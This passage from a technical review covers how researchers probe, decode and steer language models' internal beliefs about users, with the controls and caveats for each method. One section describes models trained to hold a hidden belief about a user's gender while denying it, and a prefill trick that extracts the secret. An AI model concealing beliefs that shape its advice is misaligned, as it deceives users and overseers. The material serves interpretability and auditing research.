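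Garg's floor for user attributes fits this idea because it measures what a simple classifier can learn from the text using the probe's own training examples. Any genuine lead the probe has over that floor must come from the model's knowledge or computation. For example, a model that had read about Melbourne's traffic rules could work out that the Reddit user who complained about waiting for a hook turn was in Melbourne, but a word counter could not if "hook turn" never appeared in its training examples. It is therefore reasonable to require that a probe beat the word counter before claiming that the model *infers* something about its user.

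Comparing a language model with a word counter is a poor test of whether the model represents the user at all. When someone writes "I'm 67", both can get the age right, and the model may well store it. Garg accepts this limit. Because the conversations were written to reveal the attributes, the accuracies cannot establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model, but they do not show that it lacks one. Causal tests offer another way to find out. For example, *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the direction associated with implied identity cues.

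A probe can also score below the floor when the activations contain information that the word counts lack. Suppose word counts identify 92 of 100 users correctly and a probe identifies 91, including 6 of the 8 that the word counts missed. Subtracting the word-count score from the probe's score gives −1, even though the activations add information about those 6 users. *Conditional probing* avoids this problem by training one classifier on the baseline features alone and another on those features plus the activations, then crediting the activations with the improvement. With this method, Hewitt and colleagues found that the language model RoBERTa kept some information about parts of speech into much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. Garg ran a combined test on the Othello network but not on the user conversations, so the control probes' low scores do not show that the activations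 add nothing.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual direction of probing by predicting activations from several features at once, such as word meanings and grammatical categories. They then leave out one feature and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. Applied to users, this method could show whether a user's age helps predict the activations beyond what the words already predict.

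The result of any such comparison depends on the choice of text classifier. If the classifier were a language model as knowledgeable as the one under study, it might match the probe on every conversation, and the comparison would then provide no information about the activations. Garg recommends choosing the classifier before looking at the probe scores and, where there is no obvious choice, reporting results for several of increasing strength.

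### Random labels and removed information

An older safeguard addresses a different worry, that a powerful probe may memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. A probe can succeed at this *control task* only by memorising the words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*.

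*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the property. That inference is too strong for user attributes, because a word-count classifier would pass the same test. The test is also too easy here, because whole conversations do not recur in the test data as words do. A probe can benefit from memorising random labels for words, but any probe trained on randomly labelled conversations should score near chance. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions scored 63.6%, against 10.6% with shuffled labels, but word counts alone scored 54.6%.

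*Amnesic probing* tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier on BERT's activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new classifier could beat guessing the most common label. A classifier could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's word prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Removing part-of-speech information reduced word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90%. High probe accuracy therefore did not indicate what the model used at that point.

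### User profiles grouped by wording

*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) studies a recommender system in which one language model summarises a user's reviews as a short profile, and another reads the profile and predicts how the user will rate a film. The second model's activations for different profiles formed well-separated groups. These groups followed the profiles' wording, though they could easily be mistaken for groups of users with similar tastes, such as romance fans or crime fans.

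Mamie and van den Bergh compared the groups with the genres that 1,500 users had mostly reviewed. The groups reflected the language of the profiles and matched the genres no better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.0008 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Romance fans made up 53% of all users and between 46% and 59% of each group.

A linear probe identified the user's main genre correctly 44.9% of the time. This was more often than a probe trained on shuffled labels (40.6%) but less often than always answering "romance" (53.0%). If shuffled labels had been the only control, the probe would have looked modestly successful. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter rule, that a probe's accuracy is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both always giving the most common answer and a text classifier.

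Steering did not show that the model used its apparent representation of taste. When Mamie and van den Bergh shifted the activations from romance towards crime, the probability of "crime" in a probe's output rose from 0.06 to 1.00, but crime films moved by at most 0.2 places on average in a ranking of 330. This is probably because the training data contained only films that each user had chosen to review, so the model could do well by learning how generously each user rated films, without learning what they liked. A chatbot's training is very different, so this result does not show that chatbots lack user models.

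### A dataset without telltale wording

A better dataset for user probes would need cues that a knowledgeable reader can use but a word counter cannot, because without any cues even the best probe would do no better than chance. For example, someone who "was eleven when the Berlin Wall fell" is about 48 in 2026, and someone who "was eleven when Lehman Brothers collapsed" is about 29. A word counter could learn which events go with which ages, so the test conversations would have to mention events that never appear in the training conversations. A model that knows the dates could still work out the ages.

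Topic, style and length would have to be balanced across the groups. To control for topic, Tonneau and colleagues took some of their conversation histories from a dataset in which different people had started with the same prompts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in probes of whether a model recognises that it is being tested. It rewrites prompts in a different format and matches their lengths, so that a probe cannot succeed by detecting the layout of a typical test.

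The dataset should also include users whose wording gives a false impression of them. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which abilities a request requires, using 220 requests with misleading surface cues. The probes predicted all three properties correctly in 60% of cases, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. A similar test for users would need many people like Ruth, who writes like someone far younger, and teenagers who write like executives.

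Before training any probe, researchers could check how well the user's age can be predicted from the conversations alone. If word counts predict age much better than chance, the conversations need rewriting. If neither word counts, careful human readers nor the strongest available models can predict age, researchers would learn little about the model from a probe's failure on those conversations.

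## Readers trained on what the model itself believes

So far, the right answer for a probe has been a fact about the user, such as the age assigned to a role-played character or the gender a participant reported. Such facts are often the wrong target for explaining how a model treats someone. If the model represents Ruth, who is 67, as a 20-year-old student, a probe that outputs 20 helps explain the model's answers but is marked wrong when compared with the age she gave in a survey.

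In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce used the model's own belief about the user as the label. They first measured this belief from the model's behaviour, then trained a second language model to read it from the first model's activations.

### Beliefs revealed by follow-up questions

Researchers can infer what a model believes about a user from several answers that are consistent with each other and change when the cue about the user changes. Suppose a user has mentioned the Eiffel Tower. The researcher adds a follow-up question that depends on the user's nationality without asking for it, such as a question about the exchange rate with the US dollar. If the model gives the rate for the euro, and answers "Paris" when asked for the capital, it seems to believe the user is French. If the user had mentioned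 the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo instead, the model should answer the same questions with the yen and Tokyo.

To do this at scale, Choi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge which attribute value each reply assumed. The judge chose from a list that included "none of the above", and they recorded the probability it gave to each option. They shuffled the options up to ten times, because models often favour particular positions in a list, and averaged over the orderings and replies:

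p(a) = average of P(judge picks a)

The value with the highest p(a) is the revealed belief. If the judge gives "female" a probability of 0.9 after one reply and 0.5 after another, p(female) is 0.7.

The method measures whatever assumption shapes the model's answers, which may not be the model's own inference. In Ruth's case, the company had told the chatbot to address everyone as a working professional, so its answers to follow-up questions would probably indicate an age of 35 even if its activations encode 20. Researchers therefore need to remove such instructions before collecting the labels.

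Follow-up questions can also create the belief they are meant to measure. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always a woman. For real conversations, which reveal much less than synthetic ones, they found only two requests that worked well, one for a realistic Wikipedia infobox about the user and one for a realistic obituary. Both worked only for gender, and only in the 8-billion-parameter model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, every request they tried was heavily biased.

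### Training data with clear beliefs

Choi and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called SynthSys to train their reader. Each example pairs a *system prompt*, an instruction the model receives before the conversation, with a user's question. In one, the user exercises a few times a month, according to the system prompt, and asks how many calories to eat per day. The dataset covers 80 attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values.

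An example stayed in the dataset only if the revealed belief matched the attribute in the system prompt and its probability was more than 0.01 higher than with an empty system prompt. The second condition removed cases in which the model would have made the same assumption anyway. For instance, Llama assumes by default that users are American, so an example where p(USA) was 0.70 with the system prompt and 0.72 without it would fail. About 20% of the 399,232 candidates met both conditions for the 8B model, and about 26% of 421,632 for the 70B model.

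Every belief left in the training data is correct, so the data include no users whom the model misjudged. Since the model's belief always matches the truth, a reader trained on these data cannot learn to report the belief rather than the truth. Only a test on other conversations can show which one it reports.

### The decoder

A *decoder* is a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. Choi and colleagues built theirs from a copy of the model under study. They gave it a row of question marks as placeholders, replaced the activations at those positions with ones recorded from the original model, and added a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" They then trained a small set of added weights so that the decoder's answers matched the revealed beliefs. The method is called LatentQA, after earlier work that used it for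 more general questions.

A probe must be trained separately for each attribute, but a decoder can be asked about attributes that were not in its training data. To test this, Choi and colleagues left six attributes, including gender, age group and marital status, out of the training data. The decoder for the 8B model did about as well on these attributes as asking the model an open question, or better. On a second synthetic dataset, it did worse than asking the model. Users in that dataset described themselves in stereotyped terms, and the decoder had to choose their country, occupation or religion from about 60 options each.

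The decoder read activations only at the user's question, so that it could not copy the attribute from the system prompt. This safeguard is limited because the question's tokens come after the system prompt and can attend to it. The activations at "calories", for example, may contain information about the words "a few times each month". The decoder could therefore reach high accuracy on this dataset by reading the prompt indirectly.

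### Belief and truth in real conversations

PRISM, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, is a better test because its participants reported their own demographics. For the 8B model, Choi and colleagues kept the conversations in which the infobox and the obituary indicated the same gender, whether or not it matched the user's.

The decoder identified the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. A reader that follows the model's belief, including its mistakes, should produce this pattern. How much better 73% is than guessing depends on how often the model believed users were men.

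The decoder also predicted revealed beliefs better than a linear probe trained on true gender, even though the probe had trained on other PRISM conversations and the decoder on none. Choi and colleagues take this as a reason to train on beliefs, but the two readers differed in their inputs as well as their labels. The probe received five tokens from one layer, while the decoder received the user's whole last message. Comparing decoders with each other is more informative. Those trained without the filter generally read beliefs no better than the filtered ones, and often got worse as training went on. However, the filter had removed poor examples as well as mismatched beliefs, so part of its benefit may have come from cleaner data.

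Another possibility is that the decoder makes its own guess about the user instead of reading the model's belief. It is a copy of the model, so it has the same stereotypes. If it can tell from the activations that the user asked about football, it might guess "male" for the same reason the model later writes an obituary for a man, even if the model had formed no view of the user's gender at that point. A text baseline would help test this. The baseline would be another copy trained on the same questions but given the text of the conversation instead of the activations.

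For the 70B model, the decoder matched users' true gender with an accuracy of 0.47. Asking the model directly gave 0.26 with an open question and 0.06 with multiple choice. Random guessing between a few options would score higher than 0.06, so the model was probably avoiding naming a gender by choosing an answer that fits hardly anyone, such as "non-binary". These figures are good evidence that direct questions can fail badly. They give little support to the claim that the decoder works, because always naming the same gender would score about 0.5 if men and women were equally common. Without a usable revealed belief for this model, nobody can tell whether the decoder misread its activations or correctly read a mistaken belief.

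### Steering through the decoder

Choi and colleagues set two requirements for a reading of the user model. *Consistency* means that the decoder's answer matches the revealed belief. *Control* means that changing the activations until the decoder gives a different answer changes the model's behaviour to match.

To test whether they could control the model's belief about the user, they wrote ten questions and answers describing the target belief, for example that the user lives in Lebanon, not Switzerland. They then adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each chosen to make the decoder more likely to give those answers, and put the adjusted activations back into the model. For gender, they measured the effect by starting an infobox and recording how likely the model was to fill in each gender. For other attributes, the model replied freely and the judge classified the reply.

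One decoder received activations from a single middle layer and another from every layer. They read about equally well, but steering through the all-layer decoder moved the model's behaviour towards the target for most attributes, while steering through the single-layer decoder changed the decoder's own answers but moved the model's behaviour much less. A third version, which read from inside the attention step at every layer, also read well but steered poorly. A likely reason is that the adjustment can be any change that alters the decoder's answer, including changes that don't affect the model's behaviour. The reading probes of 2024 had a milder form of the same weakness.

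A decoder trained on the earlier, general LatentQA data read the self-descriptions almost perfectly, better than the decoders trained on user beliefs, but was clearly worse than they were for steering on the same descriptions. Comparing decoders only by how well they read would therefore have led a researcher to pick the wrong one for changing the model.

In a further test, Choi and colleagues chose the edit without the decoder, using a separate method that traces which neurons contribute to an answer. They found 14 neurons that influenced the model's belief that a user was from France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They pushed these neurons towards extreme values while the model read a user's message, such as one about needing kimchi stew to start the day. As they pushed the "France" neurons harder, both the model's likelihood of writing "France" in the infobox and the decoder's likelihood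 of naming France increased. Neither decoder had been trained on such edits, and the single-layer one did as well as the other in this test.

This is the study's best evidence that the decoder reads something the model uses. The user's words stayed the same throughout, so a decoder that only recovered the text could not have tracked the change. But the test covers only country, and the behaviour it predicts is how the model fills in an infobox, which is quite different from a change in ordinary advice.

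### A vector trained for reading and writing

Choi and colleagues trained their decoder only to read, and found afterwards which designs could also steer. Holmov and colleagues trained for both reading and steering from the start. Their method, *belief self-distillation*, compresses a model's belief about a user into a short list of numbers, which must then produce the same belief in a second copy of the model that has never seen the conversation.

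To obtain the model's beliefs, the researchers first asked it multiple-choice questions about the user for each conversation c and each of 13 attributes. They varied the wording, put every option in every position and averaged the results into a probability distribution b(c). For gender, this might be 0.7 male, 0.2 female and 0.1 non-binary.

Next, they took the activations h at the last token of the conversation, at one layer, and multiplied them by a *read map* A:

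v = Ah

The models they studied have 4,096 numbers per token and v has 128, so A discards most of what the activations contain. The second copy of the model received one of the multiple-choice questions without the conversation. A *write map* B expanded v back to full size and added it to that copy's activations h₂:

h₂' = h₂ + Bv

The second copy then answered the question, giving a distribution b̂(c). Both copies stayed frozen, and training adjusted only A and B, to make b̂ as close as possible to b. The measure of distance was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

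KL(b ‖ b̂) = Σ bᵢ ln(bᵢ / b̂ᵢ)

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the second copy answered with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the gender example, the divergence would be 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085. Since the second copy knows nothing else about the conversation, it can only get closer if v carries the belief and B writes it where the model can use it.

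The researchers trained the maps for three models of similar size, using about 58,000 texts. Just under half were real conversations, and the rest were prompts written to test safety training, so the data are less natural than the label "natural conversations" suggests.

Compression removed little of the readable information. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe on the 128 numbers predicted the elicited beliefs with a macro-F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for a probe on the full activations and 0.32 for one on random vectors.

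### Stated cues and inferred beliefs

These results help explain why probes trained on stated cues fell from 0.99 to 0.43 on natural conversations with Llama, where chance is about 0.34. Holmov and colleagues conclude that a model can represent an attribute differently when it is stated than when the model infers it.

The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because the test used new requests but the same stock phrasings as the training data. Each attribute value had only four of these, such as "I don't have much money", which the researchers placed in front of everyday requests. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising a handful of sentences. Probes trained on elicited beliefs scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the stated cues. If stated and inferred attributes had nothing in common inside the model, the score on the stated cues would be near chance. More likely, a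 few stock sentences make poor training data, and the model's representations of stated and inferred attributes overlap at least in part.

### How selective the steering is

Holmov and colleagues steered the model by averaging v separately over users it classified as men and users it classified as women, then adding the difference between the two averages to the activations through B. They did the same for 86 pairs of attribute values and counted how many multiple-choice answers about the user changed. For comparison, they also steered with differences computed the same way from the full activations, and with random vectors of equal size.

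| Model | Learned vector | Full activations | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The learned write map B accounts for a good part of the advantage. When the researchers replaced B with a random map but kept v and the target direction, steering weakened in 85 of the 86 cases on Llama but only 62 on Qwen.

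The comparison favours the learned vector because training had adjusted A and B to change the answers to these same questions, while the directions from the full activations had no such training. The lead of 78% to 21% therefore shows that the training achieved its goal, but it is only partial evidence that the training found what the model uses when it talks to people. The paper's evidence on ordinary behaviour consists of individual examples, such as a story whose protagonist changed gender and a different film recommendation.

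Steering one attribute also changed the model's answers about others. On Llama, 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes changed. Some of these changes may be a fault of the method, but a selective method would also produce some, because a model that comes to believe a user is poor may reasonably lower its estimate of the user's education. In all three models, the directions for four attributes concerning the user's attitude, including trust in AI and tolerance of its errors, were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means identical). Steering such a model to test whether the user's trust affects its answers will therefore change several beliefs at once.

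The vectors for different users also share a large component, which Holmov and colleagues describe as the model's default user. In all three models this is a middle-income European man in a neutral mood, although the models assign high confidence only to his good intentions. The emoji experiments on Llama-3.2-3B also showed a male default. The remaining differences between users are arranged similarly in all three models. After a rotation to align two models' vectors, a user vector from one transferred its belief to the other in 53% to 54% of the cases where the two models disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. As with the similar results for probes, some of this similarity could come from using the same conversations and questions for every model.

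Holmov and colleagues also found that a model's belief about a user's intentions affects how readily it refuses a request.

### Decoders for any question

The Transluce decoder specialises in users, whereas *activation oracles* are decoders meant to answer any question about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the recorded activations. The last kind needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as the available text allows.

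Such a decoder may infer things about the user that the original model did not. In a post on the method, Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion. A decoder trained to predict demographics could combine the clues and report "Irish". A linear probe has less scope for this because it only takes a weighted sum of the model's activations.

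In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested a LatentQA decoder on questions such as which currency a country uses, giving it activations from a text that named the country. It got 64% right on average. The same kind of model also scored 64% when it saw the text and no activations, so success on these questions isn't evidence of what the activations contain.

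They then trained a model on biographies of invented people, so that only this model contained facts such as each person's country of origin. Given activations from a text with a person's name, the decoder identified the country in 72% of cases. But the names hinted at the countries, and when the researchers shuffled the biographies to remove the hints, accuracy fell to 3%. In another test, they trained the decoder, but not the original model, on invented people. A decoder that relied only on activations should have been unable to answer questions about these people, yet between 12% and 45% of its answers were correct, depending on the attribute.

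In user probing, the counterpart to the shuffled biographies is a set of users who don't fit the stereotype. A decoder that reports "female" for a user who asks about a pram may be reading the model's belief or relying on its own association between prams and women. Telling these apart requires users for whom the two would give different answers.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled biographies and got somewhat better results. Their oracles named the right attribute about 14% of the time for three open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. They were right 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. So oracles can pick up some knowledge that exists only in the other model, but they miss most of it.

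*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that these decoders often invent details or give answers too vague to be wrong. Some also tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. In a test of detecting sycophancy from a model's reasoning, one oracle was right only 50% of the time, which is chance. But when its answers to one sycophantic case and one ordinary case were compared, it had given "Yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic case 83% of the time. So if an oracle answers "No" when asked whether a model thinks its user is distressed, the answer may reflect only the oracle's tendency to say "No".

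Sampling several answers and keeping only the cases where they agree can improve accuracy. In a game where the model was hiding a secret word, an oracle's single answers were right 47% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94%, but only 19% of the cases remained. The gain could be smaller for beliefs about users, because a decoder that has learned a stereotype will repeat it across all ten samples. Bauer and colleagues expect more improvement from better training tasks, such as those used to produce Anthropic's natural-language readings of Claude.

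### Decoders that show their evidence

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made the decoder's answers easier to check. An encoder reduces the activations at each token to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and the decoder receives only these. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it cannot select concepts to suit a particular answer. Huang and colleagues trained the decoder on web text, then on the Transluce user data with gender and age left out. On these two attributes it eventually matched a decoder that read the full activations.

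A researcher can look up which concepts were active when the decoder gave its answer. An automatic system wrote a description of each concept from the texts that activate it most. When the system prompt implied that the user was male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". These could reflect a belief that the user is a man, but they could just as easily reflect male-related words in the prompt.

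Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In support, they note that a concept related to legal matters was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases. But the description of this concept also covers full stops and references to future events, so it might be active for many harmless requests too. Without a comparison with such requests, its activity is weak evidence of why the model refused.

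### Models with a planted belief

All these methods would be easier to judge if somebody knew for certain what the model believed. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made this possible by training the model to hold a particular belief about the user's gender. They trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 first-person questions about topics such as health and lifestyle, none of which revealed the user's gender. The answers suited a woman in one version and a man in another. Further examples trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender.

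After training, the models could choose the appropriate answer to new questions that had one answer suited to women and one to men, about as reliably as an ordinary model that had been told the user's gender. When asked directly, they denied having any information about the user's gender. A researcher who relied on direct questions would have missed a belief that was affecting the models' advice.

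A smaller language model then had to guess the gender. It did better when given words extracted from the secretive model's activations, while words extracted in the same way from the original Gemma didn't help. The most successful method for the gender models used no activations. The researchers started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue, and the smaller model then guessed correctly more than 90% of the time. The unfinished infobox in the Transluce study is a milder version of this method.

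Reading the activations worked less well when the user asked for the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the model can refuse such a request without using the secret, which may therefore be absent from the activations at that moment. A reader of user models could likewise miss a belief about the user because the model did not need it to respond to the latest message.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracle on the same models. They recorded activations while the user asked "What gender do you have on file for me?" and had the oracle answer "Male" or "Female". It outperformed the earlier methods that used the models' internals, though it had not been trained on activations from a model with a planted belief. Its accuracy depended heavily on training choices. An oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions got 91% right with the best setting of one training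 parameter and 65% with the next best.

A planted belief provides a known right answer, but unlike an ordinary user model, it is the same for everyone the model talks to. A reader can therefore succeed by detecting a permanent trace of the training, without reading anything about a particular user. In an earlier draft of the study, such traces were strong enough to make methods that read the activations look unrealistically good, until the researchers mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations. A closer match to an ordinary user model would be a model trained to treat users from one invented town as women and users from another as men. Its belief would vary with the conversation, and the researcher would still know what it was.

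### When the labels come from multiple-choice questions

Holmov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because a model answering freely may hedge, refuse or give an answer outside the categories. Multiple choice also yields a probability for each option. Their labels mean something different from those in the Transluce training data, because the model under study is answering a question about its user, whereas in the Transluce data it only gave advice and the judge did the classifying.

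When asked whether users had been to school or university, Llama-3.1-8B favoured university for 94% of the conversations. Many of these must have contained no sign of the user's education, but the list had no option for "can't tell". The labels therefore mix beliefs the model had formed with guesses it made only because it was asked. The judge in the Transluce study could at least choose "none of the above".

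Averaging over the order of the options also hides the difference between a model that has no belief about the user and one that has an uncertain belief. Suppose a model always puts 90% on option A. The label for this user is 0.9 benign when A is "benign" and 0.1 benign when A is "adversarial", so the average is 0.5. A model that puts 50% on each option because the evidence is evenly balanced gets the same average. In the actual data, an average of 72% to 78% of the question versions agreed with the majority answer, depending on the model, so the wording or order changed the result about a quarter of the time.

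Multiple-choice questions can also miss knowledge that the model uses elsewhere. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained on invented biographies answered over 80% of open questions about those people correctly, but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no. If beliefs about users behave the same way, a model might consistently recommend films for teenagers but give no clear answer when asked about the user's age. Labels based on that answer would miss a belief that labels based on the recommendations would capture.

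One of the 13 attributes is whether the user wants the truth, confirmation or help persuading others. When asked about the user who hopes for praise of a weak business plan, the model may well pick "confirmation". A vector trained on that answer could then detect such users and change the answer on demand. This would not show that the model represented the user's hopes when it praised the plan, because the question came from the researcher, not the conversation.

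## Changing or removing the user representation

A model can hold information about its user that doesn't affect its answers. The information that attention copies between tokens isn't limited to what the answer will need, and the residual stream keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer cancels it.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave open-weight models pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with race. The models' decisions showed no bias, although their activations still distinguished the groups. Steering the models along this difference changed decisions in one direction but hardly at all in the other. Auditing the ordinary decisions would therefore have missed a bias that steering could bring out, while a probe alone would have suggested that those decisions were biased when they were not.

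### What adding and removing can show

If adding a vector changes the answer in the predicted way, the model can respond to that representation. The representation may still have had no effect before the researcher intervened. To test that, the researcher can leave the cue in the conversation and remove the representation:

h' = h − α(v̂·h)v̂

Here v̂ is a direction scaled to length 1, v̂·h is the size of the activation vector's component along v̂, and α sets how much of that component is removed. With α = 1, the formula removes all of it. For example, if h = (2, 1) and v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), then v̂·h = 2 and h' = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v̂. If the cue then stops affecting the answer, its effect depended on that direction.

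A removal that doesn't change the model's behavior is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the information or may have a second copy of it in other directions. In the amnesic probing experiments, Elazar and colleagues had to remove many directions before new classifiers could no longer detect the property.

### Film recommendations with and without cues

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (August 2026) applied this test to film recommendations. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of conversations, each with five exchanges. In one version, every user message contained a cue to the same group, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference, but never named the group. The neutral version covered the same topics in the same order, with neutral details in place of the cues. Both versions ended with the same request for five films. The cues covered nine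 groups: three by race, two by gender and four by age. The researchers tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

They measured the change in the films in two ways. *Plot distance* is 1 minus the cosine similarity between two vectors, each representing the plot summaries of one list. The *tagged share* is the proportion of the five films that GPT-4o associates with the group, such as Spike Lee's films for Black users. For single cues, the researchers subtracted the share in the neutral list. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o's tags for 93% of films on race but only 63% on age.

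Cues for Black users and for children significantly changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues for white users did not significantly change any model's recommendations. Each model's recommendations changed significantly for four to seven of the nine groups.

The researchers then compared the activations at the last token of the request. Their *normalised activation difference* is

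s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If the cued and neutral activations differ by (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and the request alone gives a vector of length 10, then s = 0.5. Dividing by the request's length makes layers comparable, since the residual stream grows from layer to layer. The researchers averaged s over the ten layers where patching the last token's activations from the cued conversation into the neutral one brought the model's next-token probabilities closest to those for the cued conversation.

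Films generally changed more in conversations with a larger s. For cues to Black users, the correlation between s and the tagged share was between 0.72 and 0.85, depending on the model. The highest correlation in the study was 0.87, between s and plot distance for Asian cues on Llama-3-8B. For cues to white users, the correlation between s and plot distance was never above 0.34.

The correlation is weak evidence of a user model because s does not measure the direction of the difference. A conversation with more distinctive content tends to change both the activations and the films, whether or not the model estimates anything about the user. The correlations for white users are low partly because their films barely change, which leaves little variation for s to correlate with. The researchers claim only a chain from cue to activations to films, not that the model first infers who the user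 is.

### Two cues at once

In a second experiment, the conversations contained cues to two attributes, such as race and gender. For the three models with a reported comparison, the plot distance was 28% to 38% less than the sum of the distances for each cue alone.

Some of that shortfall may come from adding the two single-cue distances. Changing any detail in a conversation can alter the list a little, and the sum counts this general effect twice. For example, if the general effect contributes 0.05 and each cue adds another 0.05, each cue alone gives a distance of 0.10, for a sum of 0.20. The two cues together give 0.15, which is 25% less, even though their own effects add up exactly. The tagged shares fit this explanation. For the first attribute in each pair, where the researchers corrected for the neutral list, the average departure from exact addition was only −0.0007.

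That average doesn't show a few interactions. On Llama-3-8B, cues to a Black woman raised the share of films tagged for race by 0.216 but the share tagged for gender by only 0.028. Cues to every other combination of race and gender raised the share tagged for gender by at least 0.08. One kind of film can crowd out another in a list of five. Only 12 of the 405 interactions tested were significant.

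The activation difference for two cues was close to a weighted sum of the differences for each cue alone. The sum scored 0.65 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, compared with 0.44 for the better of the two single-cue differences. The score fell to about 0.10 when the researchers took the single-cue differences from another conversation about the same groups. If every cue that a user is Black mainly added the same "this user is Black" vector, the differences from the other conversation should have worked much better. So most of what a cue changes seems to be specific to the conversation.

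### Removing the direction

For the removal test, the researchers averaged each attribute's activation differences across conversations, which keeps only the part the conversations share. They also subtracted any overlap with the other attribute in the pair. They then removed the resulting direction at two to six layers while the model wrote its list. They ran the test in 18 settings, covering three models, three pairs of attributes and two possible targets in each pair.

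The targeted share of films fell significantly in seven of them, and in three of those the films tagged for the other attribute stayed the same. The researchers tried strengths from 0.5 to 5 and chose the one that reduced the targeted share most, which biases the results in the method's favour. The table compares five settings at that strength with exact removal.

| Model and cues | Direction removed | Targeted share, α = 1 | Targeted share, best α | Other attribute's share, best α |
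|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, race and gender | Gender | −0.009 | −0.169 (α = 5) | +0.004 |
| Mistral-7B, gender and age | Gender | −0.005 | −0.039 (α = 5) | −0.003 |
| Llama-3-8B, race and gender | Race | −0.017 | −0.030 (α = 2) | +0.002 |
| Qwen3-8B, race and age | Race | −0.059 | −0.130 (α = 4) | −0.104 |
| Qwen3-8B, gender and age | Gender | +0.018 | −0.030 (α = 5) | −0.128 |

The effects in the first three rows are selective. But on Qwen3-8B, removing the gender direction reduced age-related films four times as much as gender-related ones.

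The formula multiplies the component along the direction by 1 − α, so strengths above 1 reverse the component rather than just removing it. At α = 5, it also becomes four times as large, going from 2 to −8 in the toy example. The best selective result, a fall of 0.169 on Mistral-7B, almost disappears at exact removal (α = 1). It shows that the model can be pushed away from gendered films, but is weak evidence about whether gender cues normally work through this direction. At exact removal, the targeted share fell significantly in only three of the 18 settings. Two of these used the race direction on Qwen3-8B, where the fall of 0.059 is the study's best evidence that a model was using the direction.

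The stronger edits also changed much else. At α = 5, 39% to 59% of the recommendations overlapped with the original ones, compared with 76% to 89% at exact removal. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 percentage points, so such a test can miss a large change in the answers.

Even exact removal of a user direction may push activations outside their normal range, because the component along that direction need not be zero in a neutral conversation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention this risk for individual neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and in their main tests they set neurons to their average value instead of zero. For a user direction, a natural replacement would be the component's value in the matched neutral conversation.

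### Random directions and plain instructions

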